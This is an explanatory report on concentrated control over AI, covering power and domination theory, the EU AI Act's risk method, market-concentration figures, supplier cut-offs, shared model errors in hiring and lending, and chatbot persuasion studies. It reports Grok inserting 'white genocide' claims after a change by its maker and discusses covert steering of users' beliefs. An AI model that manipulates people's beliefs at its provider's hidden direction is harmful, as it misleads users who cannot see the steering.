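# Concentrated Control over AI and the Limits of Risk-Focused Regulation

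## What do "power asymmetry" and "risk-focused regulation" mean?

A small number of companies develop the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that most people use, and a few governments have the authority to direct or restrain those companies. Whoever controls a system decides what it will answer, who may use it, what it costs and what happens to the records of each conversation. The people who depend on it can rarely check those decisions and almost never reverse them. This is a power asymmetry, in which one party can change another's options or treatment, and the other can neither respond in a comparable way nor make the first justify its actions.

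Governments have mostly regulated AI to address problems other than who controls it. Risk-focused regulation means rules that identify possible harms, estimate how likely and severe they are, and require precautions in proportion. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its method comes from laws on faulty products, contaminated meat and failing banks, and people who study AI governance disagree about whether such a method can affect who controls AI. They disagree partly because the everyday meanings of "power" and "risk" are too loose for this argument.

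### Power over other people

"Power" can mean ability. Someone who cannot draw, but can now produce a decent illustration with an image generator, has gained this kind of power, which philosophers call "power to". In *Automatic Authorities*, Seth Lazar (2024) distinguishes it from "power over", which is a relation between people. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She might make his life better or worse, change his options, or change what he believes and wants. Courts and companies already use AI in all three ways. A court that consults a risk score before deciding who waits for trial in jail directly affects the defendant's prospects. A company that sets its chatbot to refuse certain requests takes an option away from users, and one that ranks the news for them influences their beliefs.

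Power over someone is not wrong in itself. Alice also exercises it when she changes Bob's mind with good evidence. The amount of power matters, and Lazar measures it by degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how much is at stake for the person affected. Choosing which advertisements Bob sees is a low degree of power, and deciding whether he lives or dies is close to the highest. Scope is how much of his life the power covers. Concentration is how few people hold the power, which Lazar measures by counting how many people a single holder has power over. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) apply the same measures to the large internet platforms and trace control up to the chief executives. They expect power to grow on all three measures if platform companies also come to control the AI systems that act on people's behalf.

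A system can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. Hospital software that decides who sees a doctor first has a high degree of power but a very narrow scope. A search engine may have little power over any one reader and yet reach nearly everyone. Small effects on many people can add up. In Lazar's example, a company that could shift each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent would have almost no power over any one of them, but might still decide the election.

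Concentration of power is the gathering of such abilities in the hands of a few companies, governments or individuals. It varies widely in degree. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves "extreme" for cases in which AI enables a person or group to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest it. Most of what people complain about today falls well short of that. Spreading the technology more widely would not necessarily solve the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, points out that wide diffusion makes powerful capabilities harder to monitor, and that the consequences of both concentration and diffusion depend on whether people can contest decisions and hold someone accountable for them.

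### Power that nobody uses

Suppose a company could manipulate its users but never does. Whether that power makes the users less free depends on what freedom is. On the view usually associated with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, a person is free to the extent that nobody obstructs them, so the company's unused power doesn't reduce its users' freedom. The political philosopher Philip Pettit disagrees. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. Nobody obstructs the slave, but he watches his master's moods and adjusts his behaviour to suit them, because the master could interfere at any moment.

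Pettit calls this condition domination. One person dominates another to the extent that they have the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Even a kind master dominates, because having the capacity is enough. The phrase "with impunity and at will" excludes people who would face consequences for abusing their position. Because the definition refers to "certain choices", someone can be dominated in one part of life and free in the rest. Freedom, on this account, is non-domination, and it requires what Pettit calls antipower, which is some means of controlling, or answering back to, those who could interfere. He does not object to all interference, such as when a friend locks an alcoholic's drinks cupboard and the alcoholic is grateful for it.

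Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies this idea to AI, mostly to the algorithms that select advertisements and social media posts. In one of his cases, a man shopping online for an engagement ring opens a private browser window because he fears that advertisements for rings will appear on devices his partner can see. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit a system he does not control. Hamilton admits that the stakes here are low, but they are higher in his political cases. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to build a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access. Hamilton grants that this decision may have been reasonable, but he is troubled that a private company had the power to make it.

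He also concedes that recent research has eased some of the fears about how social media algorithms affect people's opinions. These findings would weaken an argument based on harm, but not his, because the companies have the capacity to influence opinions whether or not they have used it. This makes his idea appealing but also hard to test, since a study that finds no harm does not count against it.

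Hamilton argues that users cannot easily leave, since avoiding Google's data collection would mean giving up most of the internet, including for work. Leaving is also only a partial escape, because someone who deletes every account is still governed by politicians whom the remaining users helped to elect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) treats a more serious objection as the most common one to Pettit: the definition is too broad. A strong man could overpower his weaker neighbours, and a nurse could hurt a patient. If every capacity to interfere is domination, then domination is everywhere and gives little reason for complaint. Dorothea Gädeke argues in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* that a mugger with a passing opportunity lacks the standing that society gives to a slaveholder. The most useful fix, at least for AI, is to count only what someone could do without facing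 a penalty. Almost any large AI company could mistreat its users, so it is more useful to ask whether it would be penalised for doing so.

That repair affects what kind of regulation can reduce domination. Pettit's followers hold that a powerful party cannot reduce domination by promising to behave, since it can withdraw the promise. But the political theorist Frank Lovett argues that rules do reduce domination if everyone knows them and someone else reliably enforces them, even when the powerful wrote them for their own benefit. Others find this hard to accept, pointing to racial segregation in the American South, where the laws were public and the authorities enforced them. In theory, domination can also exist without power asymmetry, since two equally good gunslingers are at each other's mercy. In AI, the two nearly always occur together.

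### The parties and the supply chain

The AI Act distinguishes two main parties, defined in *Article 3*. A provider is a company that develops an AI model or system and places it on the market under its own name, even if it charges nothing. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system, such as a bank that screens loan applications with software it has bought. People who use a system only for private, non-professional purposes are not deployers.

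Much of the argument concerns general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its provider has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The provider gives up much of its control because it cannot recall the copies. An AI agent plans and takes actions towards a goal with little human input, such as booking a flight rather than only listing those available.

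These products depend on several layers of suppliers. Chip makers produce the specialised processors, and data centre operators house them in bulk and sell the computing power. Model developers use it to train and run models. Application companies build the chatbots, coding tools and office software that people see. One company may work in several layers, and a company in any layer can have power over those above it if they have nowhere else to buy. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, attributes the industry's consolidation to scale, since few organisations can afford the computing power, data and infrastructure that modern AI requires. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) proposes judging AI infrastructure by how far others depend on it and how easily they could replace it, as well as by its safety and accuracy.

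### Risk, and what regulators do about it

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm. It gives no formula, but risk analysts often multiply the two, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring 5,000 people comes to five expected injuries, the same as a one-in-ten chance of injuring 50. Much of the later criticism starts from the fact that this calculation leaves out who runs the system. *Risk levels*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states the principle that follows from the definition: the higher the risk, the stricter the regulation. A low-risk system such as a spam filter therefore faces almost no rules.

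For the most advanced general-purpose models, the Act addresses systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to their high-impact capabilities. One example is the risk that a new model might help criminals break into computer networks. The EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, sets out steps for handling such risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the Code's commitments, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains how they fit together.

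1. Identify. The provider lists the systemic risks that could stem from the model and writes scenarios for how each might come about. Here, a scenario might have a gang with modest skills using the model to attack a hospital.
2. Analyse. It gathers evidence on each risk from sources such as the research literature, past incidents and tests of the model itself. One kind of test compares what people can do with the model's help and without it. From all this the provider estimates probability and severity.
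3. Decide what is acceptable. It compares the estimate with criteria that it fixed beforehand, and on that basis decides whether to go ahead with development or release.
4. Mitigate. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards, for instance training the model to refuse certain requests, and then repeats the assessment until the remaining risk is acceptable.

The procedure assumes that people can list the harms in advance, an assumption that *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) says regulators rarely question. The step that bears most directly on power is deciding how much risk is acceptable, because providers create the risk and, as CSET notes, also choose the level they will tolerate. They must choose it early, so that they cannot relax it just before a launch, and must explain their reasoning to the EU's AI Office before they put the model on the market.

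Older forms of risk-based regulation worked differently. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the method's popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when politicians believed that heavy regulation was holding industry back. Regulators had too few inspectors to watch every firm, so they ranked firms by risk to decide where to send them. In European meat safety, farmers and abattoirs share information about possible hazards, and animals that show signs of one are examined further. Australia's financial regulator began to adopt a risk-based approach in 1999 and openly accepted that some institutions would fail. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation*, found that in all such systems regulators start from risks instead of rules and decide how much risk they will tolerate, usually with politicians and the press in mind. They were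 writing just after the credit crisis of 2007–9, when many people in Britain thought that risk-based supervision had failed to protect the public from the collapse of the banks.

The AI Act also draws on the related tradition of product safety. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha calls it product safety legislation at heart because it treats AI systems as goods that manufacturers must make safe before selling them. Companies' own safety plans have similar origins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades them against criteria that combine newer AI practices with methods from aviation, nuclear power and banking. Even judged by its own aims, this approach fits frontier models imperfectly, because most AI risk standards predate those models and were written with narrower systems in mind, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

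Policymakers in Europe and elsewhere have nonetheless come to discuss AI usually in terms of risk. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, found that the reports treated governance only as risk mitigation, described harms as individual rather than systemic, and hardly considered slowing or refusing the technology. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who describes risk regulation as usually concerned with aggregate outcomes. A power asymmetry is a relation between particular parties and can persist even when aggregate outcomes look good.

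Sources disagree about whether risk-focused regulation, which is built to reduce harm, can also limit who holds power. Some say it can if regulators extend it. The ethics statement of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for example, describes a view in which safeguards against the consolidation of technological power are a foundation of long-term safety. Others say that limiting power requires another kind of law. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that risk tiers leave control over the upstream layers underexamined, and they propose constitutional checks and balances. Still others think risk-focused regulation makes matters worse, including Fry, who argues that the way regulators construct and calculate risk reproduces existing inequalities.

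## How concentrated is control over AI in 2026?

Control over AI is tightly concentrated in some layers of the supply chain and fairly open in others. Five American companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and three companies account for about 84 per cent of AI assistant use. Yet the number of companies developing language models has multiplied since 2024, prices have fallen steeply, and the most popular assistant has lost market share to its rivals.

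Market share, control of an input and control inside a company are different things, though figures on them are often grouped together. Market share is a company's portion of the sales, users or capacity in a market. Control of an input means supplying something that other companies need and cannot easily get elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, has more users than any other AI developer but owns very little of the hardware its models run on. Control inside a company concerns who decides what the company does, which market figures do not measure.

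### Chips and computing power

Nvidia has long dominated the market for AI chips. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors at 90 per cent. That figure dates from 2023, and Google has since become a serious alternative with chips that it designs and Broadcom supplies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *AI chips* that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

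Demand for AI chips is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Nvidia therefore depends on a few companies, some of which design competing chips.

Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated even as the number of chip designs has grown. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Google, Nvidia's main challenger in chips, was already the largest owner, largely because of its own chips. The estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they miss some chips, including any that smugglers took into China. The distribution by country is even more uneven, with about 72 per cent of the AI computing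 power sold since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used, rather than how much they owned, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes where they get it. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that could perform the same number of operations per second.

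| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
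| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The last column matters most for power. Google rents computing power to Anthropic while competing with it for users, so it could raise the rent or put its own models first when capacity runs short. Anthropic has some protection because it rents from several suppliers, recently adding SpaceX, and because those suppliers want the income. Still, even a company with many customers cannot serve them or train a new model without enough computing power.

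The five developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million some months later. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or selects advertisements and social media posts. Its owners could move some of it to frontier AI, so ownership is a better guide than current use to who could build the next generation of models.

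Few companies can afford to build more computing capacity. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology firms invested $400 billion in 2025 and are forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026. OpenAI, which rents its computing power, has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### Models, prices and open weights

The market for models looks much more competitive. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of models in use rose from 22 to 453. Its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 per cent over the same period.

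The OECD also tracks the AI Economic Frontier, its term for the models that offer the best performance available at their price. The number of developers on this frontier has risen from two to eight in three years, and each tends to stay on it for only a few months. This is good evidence that buyers have a choice, but weaker evidence of competition to build the most capable systems, because a developer can reach the frontier with a cheap model of middling quality. The OECD itself calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it.

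Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. A company that hands more of its work to AI agents may see its bill rise even as the price per token falls, because an agent may use up to a thousand times as many tokens as an ordinary request. By one estimate, a single answer cost 4 cents in 2023, and a complex task carried out by an agent costs an average of $1.20 in 2026. These are different products, so the comparison doesn't show a price rise.

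Open-weight models are the strongest evidence against the idea that a few companies control AI. The best of them are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. A business can download a model, adapt it and run it on hardware it chooses. The OECD credits open models with lowering the cost of entry, putting pressure on established companies' prices and making customers less dependent on a few providers. It also warns that they can draw users into one company's wider set of products.

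How much independence open-weight models bring depends on the user. France's competition authority distinguishes companies that build their own model, those that download an open-weight one and those that reach someone else's model over the internet. The last group is the most dependent, since the developer can change the price or cut off access. Companies using open weights avoid that risk, but they need skilled staff and enough computing power, which many will rent from the same cloud companies. They also depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish new models, because an old copy keeps working but falls further behind newer ones.

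### What the 84 per cent measures

The most widely quoted figure on concentration comes from the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), the French competition authority's opinion on AI agents. It states that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together accounted for more than 84 per cent of the world sector in May 2026. The authority credits the figure to Sensor Tower, a company that sells data on app and website use.

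Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's market shares for the end of May: 46.4 per cent for OpenAI's ChatGPT, 27.7 per cent for Google's Gemini and 10.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude, or 84.4 per cent combined. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) bases market share on unique users across mobile apps and the web, so these figures do not measure shares of revenue, computing power or work done.

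The percentages appear to be shares of all the assistants' audiences added together, so someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted twice. Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet, reports the monthly users behind the percentages as 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion every time. Although the French authority writes of "AI agents", the percentages include people who only ask these assistants questions.

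By time spent in assistant apps, the top three in early 2026 were instead ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, with nearly 90 per cent of the total between them. Claude falls out of the top three on this measure, partly because so many of its users reach it on the web. Neither measure counts people who use a model inside another company's product, such as the programming tool Cursor or the search assistant Perplexity, both of which offer Claude.

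### The concentration index

Adding up the top three shares hides how unequal they are. Three companies with 28 per cent each would have the same 84 per cent between them as one giant and two minnows. Economists therefore often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of every company in the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is a company's share in per cent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of ten equal companies scores 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large companies more weight.

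For AI assistants in May 2026, the three leaders contribute:

46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 2,153 + 767 + 106 = 3,026

Other assistants shared the remaining 15.6 per cent, each with less than 5 per cent. Together they add at most about 75 points, so the index lies between roughly 3,030 and 3,100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. By this measure, the assistant market is slightly less concentrated than one split equally among three companies, which would score 3,333.

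The chatbot market used to be more concentrated. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), cites figures that put ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic at about 86 per cent in the year to March 2025 and about 65 per cent in January 2026. On those figures, ChatGPT's contribution to the index fell from 7,396 to 4,225. The result for May is based on users rather than traffic, so it does not continue that series, but Sensor Tower's data on users also show ChatGPT losing share.

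The index depends heavily on how one defines the market. If people increasingly treat assistants and search engines as substitutes, the right market would include both, and Google's share would be much larger. The index would be different again for a market of programming tools.

### Routes to the user

The French authority opened its inquiry in January 2026 on its own initiative and received about 40 contributions. Its opinion is advisory and does not accuse any company of breaking the law. Most of it concerns why a new AI product is easy to launch but hard to expand.

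Launching an AI assistant is easy because a newcomer can use someone else's model. Reaching users is harder, because established companies can put their own assistants into products people already use. Microsoft puts Copilot into its office software, Google puts Gemini into Android phones, and Meta puts Meta AI into WhatsApp. These companies also hold data that newcomers cannot easily match, and those with a search engine have readier access to up-to-date information. Each additional user raises costs because every answer uses computing power. *AI agents*, an English summary of the Autorité de la concurrence's opinion, adds that an assistant becomes more useful and harder to leave when it remembers its user's history.

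The authority's larger worry is that assistants are turning into platforms. Users can already play music from Spotify without leaving ChatGPT, and may soon be able to shop there. If an assistant gives one answer instead of a page of links, its developer influences which shops and publishers people see. That influence is still small in retail, where AI assistants account for less than 5 per cent of visits to French shopping sites, but the authority thinks the share could approach 25 per cent by 2030.

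The authority asked ChatGPT and Gemini 550 shopping questions to see how assistants choose their sources. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that for questions about what to buy, ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit 87.4 per cent of the time but cited it in only 1 per cent of its answers. The authority warns that its tests are not statistically significant, and an assistant may have good reasons to read a page without citing it. But users could not have told from the citations which site ChatGPT consulted most.

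WhatsApp shows how a company can control an important input without a large share of the market for AI assistants. In January 2026 Meta barred rival general-purpose assistants from the service that businesses use to reach people on WhatsApp. Meta's own assistant had less than 1 per cent of chatbot traffic that month, so it would barely affect an index of concentration among assistants. But small rivals such as Luzia and Zapia relied on WhatsApp because they had no comparable channels of their own. ChatGPT could manage without it because people already used its website and app. In June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore access while its investigation continued.

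The French authority makes six non-binding recommendations. It mostly wants governments to enforce existing laws, and companies to let users take their data elsewhere and to agree on open technical standards.

### Is rivalry already intense?

ICLE thinks the alarm is premature. In the French consultation, it described itself as a non-profit research centre. Non-profit status doesn't show who funds its work, which readers would want to know because its argument favours some of the world's richest companies, though the argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

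ICLE argues that regulators are treating AI as a repeat of social media. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which makes a large one hard to leave, but chatbot users get no comparable benefit from other users. ICLE also argues that data are becoming less of an obstacle, partly because developers can generate artificial training data, and that investors keep financing new companies. OpenAI and Anthropic became leaders even though established technology companies had more data and more customers. Meta could offer its assistant to WhatsApp's enormous user base, yet the assistant attracted hardly any traffic.

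Events since the paper's January figures support ICLE's argument in one respect. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that many people stopped using ChatGPT in March 2026 in protest at OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and that Claude overtook it in Apple's App Store. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reported that the number of people uninstalling ChatGPT peaked at roughly 200 per cent above its average. Claude's share of American users rose from 4.4 per cent to nearly 14 per cent in the year to May. People evidently can leave an assistant when they dislike what its maker does. That is harder to say of the large internet platforms Hamilton had in mind. However, those who moved to Claude went from one of the three leading companies to another.

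Gemini's rise fits ICLE's argument less well. Gemini has taken more of ChatGPT's share of users than any start-up has, and Huang attributes its growth partly to Android and Google's other services. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* makes a similar point about rivals that own their ecosystems. Meta's failure shows that an existing audience is not enough, but Google's success suggests that it helps a great deal when the product is good. The fall in ChatGPT's share can therefore be evidence both of competition and of an older giant extending its reach.

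The OECD accepts that competition between models is lively, but describes the risks to competition as "real, persistent and expected to intensify" because the leading companies increasingly operate in several layers at once. These companies can favour their own products, bundle AI with software that customers already need, or give selected partners early access to their best models. They could do this even while model prices keep falling.

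The OECD and ICLE both acknowledge that regulators can act too early or too late. They disagree about which mistake is more likely, largely because they focus on different parts of the AI industry. ICLE's evidence is mostly about assistants, where market shares have moved quickly and users have switched. The OECD gives more weight to chips, data centres and cloud services, which take years and billions of dollars to build. Current figures favour ICLE's view of assistants and the OECD's view of computing power. How long competition between assistants lasts will depend partly on whether companies without data centres can keep renting them on reasonable terms.

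### Who decides inside a company

Market figures don't show who within a company decides what its model will refuse to do or which customers it will serve. Formal control usually begins with shareholder votes. If a founder owns 10 per cent of a company's shares, and each of those shares carries ten votes while everyone else's carry one, the founder has about 53 per cent of the votes. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both have shares with extra votes, and their founders' voting power far exceeds their financial stake.

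Other companies divide control differently. OpenAI began as a non-profit organisation and split in 2025 into a non-profit foundation and a profit-making subsidiary that runs ChatGPT. Google DeepMind answers to Google, and xAI is now part of SpaceX. Legal structure doesn't fully show who has control, because a board that can dismiss a chief executive may never dare to, and a small technical team may in practice be the only people who can change how a model behaves. Two companies with identical market shares could therefore differ greatly in how many people must agree before a model's instructions change.

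Governments can also override the people who run AI companies. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all non-Americans from two of its most capable models, and lifted the order a few weeks later. A French business using those models had no say in the decision, regardless of how much AI companies competed with each other.

### From market figures to power

Lazar measures power by its concentration, degree and scope. The figures are mainly useful for measuring concentration, since they suggest how many people a single company can affect. They are much less useful for measuring degree, because a user who asks for recipes counts the same as one who asks for medical advice. They also don't measure scope, because someone who asks an assistant one question a month counts the same as someone whose assistant manages their email, money and calendar.

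The figures also leave out people who never chose an AI product, such as loan applicants whom a bank assesses with a model. The bank is the customer and can switch suppliers, but the applicant cannot, and may not know which model the bank used. More competition between developers might give the bank a better price without giving the applicant any way to challenge the decision.

The index also does not reflect what competitors have in common. The companies behind the three leading assistants would count as independent even if their assistants all refused the same requests, or if they all rented computing power from the same supplier. All three companies are American, so a user in France who switches from one to another gains no protection against a US government order that covers them all.

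## How does control of a widely used model become power over people?

A model that only answers questions, scores applications or recommends products can still give its provider power over people. The provider's rules apply to everyone who uses the model. Other businesses come to depend on it, and institutions that rely on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. A model can also change what people believe, and its provider can spend the revenue on political campaigns.

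### One company's rules for every user

A provider shapes its model's behaviour mainly through post-training and the system prompt. In post-training, after the model has learned from a huge body of text, the provider trains it to answer in some ways and avoid others. The provider can later add a system prompt, written instructions that accompany every conversation and that users usually don't see. The provider can rewrite these instructions in minutes, and the change can reach every user the same day.

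In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) use the episode in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* to illustrate a common worry that companies could steer the beliefs of millions through system prompts or training. Grok's change was so clumsy that people noticed at once. A chatbot that slightly favoured some sources over others would be harder to spot, because each user sees only their own conversations.

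A provider can also impose a rule without meaning to. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open-weight models from ten providers on a simulated hiring task, before and after post-training. The post-trained versions were 3.6 per cent less likely to pick older applicants for an interview, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. For one family of models, the paper traced the age bias to a stage in which the model learns from example answers, which was also the stage that most improved its judgement of applicants' qualifications. Every employer who used such a model would be applying the same bias against older applicants, even though the developers probably never intended it.

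Users can switch to another model, and many left ChatGPT in March 2026 over OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Switching works well when the rule is visible and the person it affects is the customer, as when a chatbot refuses a request and the user tries another. It doesn't help someone who has no reason to suspect that a chatbot left out an argument, or a job applicant, who cannot choose the employer's software. Outside testing would help reveal hidden rules. Velez and colleagues point out that covert steering has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could regularly send it the same questions and look for changes.

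### Businesses that build on someone else's model

Most companies that sell AI products pay to run their customers' requests on another company's model instead of training their own. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) cites an estimate that these payments passed $37 billion in 2025, three times the previous year's total. Nine in ten companies in one 2025 intake of Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, had built their business around AI, and nearly all of those depended on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All three providers also sell their own applications, so a start-up may be paying a competitor for the model its product depends on.

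Windsurf, a coding tool, lost most of its access to Anthropic's Claude models in June 2025. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), he thought it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and said Anthropic was also short of computing power. Ramzanali and Wheeler call the decision a "kill switch" against a competitor. Many businesses would recognise Kaplan's reasons, since few want to supply a rival, but Windsurf's customers lost a model they relied on because of a deal they had no part in.

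A larger case followed in August 2026, after SpaceX agreed to buy the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026).

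Cursor's response is good evidence that customers can protect themselves. According to *OpenAI Cut Cursor's Access Over Just 5% of Its Usage* (2026), from the newsletter The Business Index, Cursor put OpenAI's share of its traffic at 5 per cent. Its users could choose among several companies' models, including one that Cursor had built with SpaceX's AI division. A business that buys from several suppliers in this way can lose one without much damage.

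Few start-ups have an owner that builds frontier models, though. A small company that has tested and tuned its product around one model must repeat much of that work to switch to another, and the other leading providers may also compete with it. Companies with the staff to run open-weight models can use them to avoid depending on a provider.

A supplier can also affect its customers without cutting anyone off. A start-up that expects to lose access if it competes too directly might build something else. This resembles the caution of Pettit's slave. It is hard to tell how common this is, because nobody would record the products that founders decided not to build. Ramzanali and Wheeler want neutrality rules to prevent suppliers from discriminating against customers that compete with them.

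### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a particular sound applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so almost everyone who deserves a loan can get one by trying other lenders. If all ten follow the same model's decisions, an applicant wrongly refused by one lender will also be refused by the other nine, and the chance of being refused everywhere is one in ten.

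A shared model need not change the total number of mistakes. If ten lenders each wrongly refuse one in ten sound applicants, a sound applicant who tries all ten receives one wrongful refusal on average, whether or not the lenders share a model. Independent errors spread these refusals across many people, but with a shared model, one applicant in ten gets all ten refusals and the rest get none.

| Arrangement | Chance that all ten refuse a sound applicant | Average wrongful refusals per applicant |
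|---|---|---|
| Ten independent lenders, each wrong 10% of the time | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |
| Two independent models, five lenders on each, both wrong 10% of the time | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| One shared model, wrong 10% of the time | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| One shared model, wrong 2% of the time | 1 in 50 | 0.2 |

The last row contains the best argument for sharing a model. The shared model makes a fifth as many wrongful refusals as independent lenders do, and its developer can correct a mistake for all ten lenders at once. Yet far more people are refused by all ten than when the lenders decide independently. Real lenders fall somewhere between these two cases, since even human loan officers read the same credit files.

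Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using answers from more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A bank that replaces its model with a better one may therefore make more of the same mistakes as its competitors.

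Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 models and real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would have received no interview anywhere. When the firms used models chosen at random, around 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so this figure overstates the share wrongly shut out.

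Bone and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models, though these were small models, not the leading assistants. All ten models rejected the same applicant in 5.6 per cent of cases before post-training and in 17.3 per cent afterwards. The rate varied between 12.2 and 21.7 per cent across groups defined by race, sex and age, mainly because of bias against older applicants. The researchers contrast this with an earlier study of human employers, whose discrimination against black applicants varied greatly from firm to firm, so an applicant rejected by one prejudiced employer could still hope to find a fairer one.

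More surprisingly, sharing a model benefited some applicants in Kim and colleagues' own simulations. When each firm had one vacancy and applicants could choose among offers, those who found work got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model. The most highly ranked people received several offers and could take their favourite. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to find work when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model. That helps people who lack the time to send out dozens of applications.

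However, the job satisfaction average includes only people who found work, and shared errors do the most damage to those who don't. Lending also differs from hiring. If the number of jobs is fixed, an applicant who loses out makes room for someone else, but a lender that wrongly refuses a sound borrower may make one fewer loan.

### How far can a chatbot change people's minds?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the recent experiments on political persuasion, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model that the researchers had instructed to change their minds. A single conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points, or 41 per cent, further than a written message from the same model,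 which implies a total effect of about 10 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

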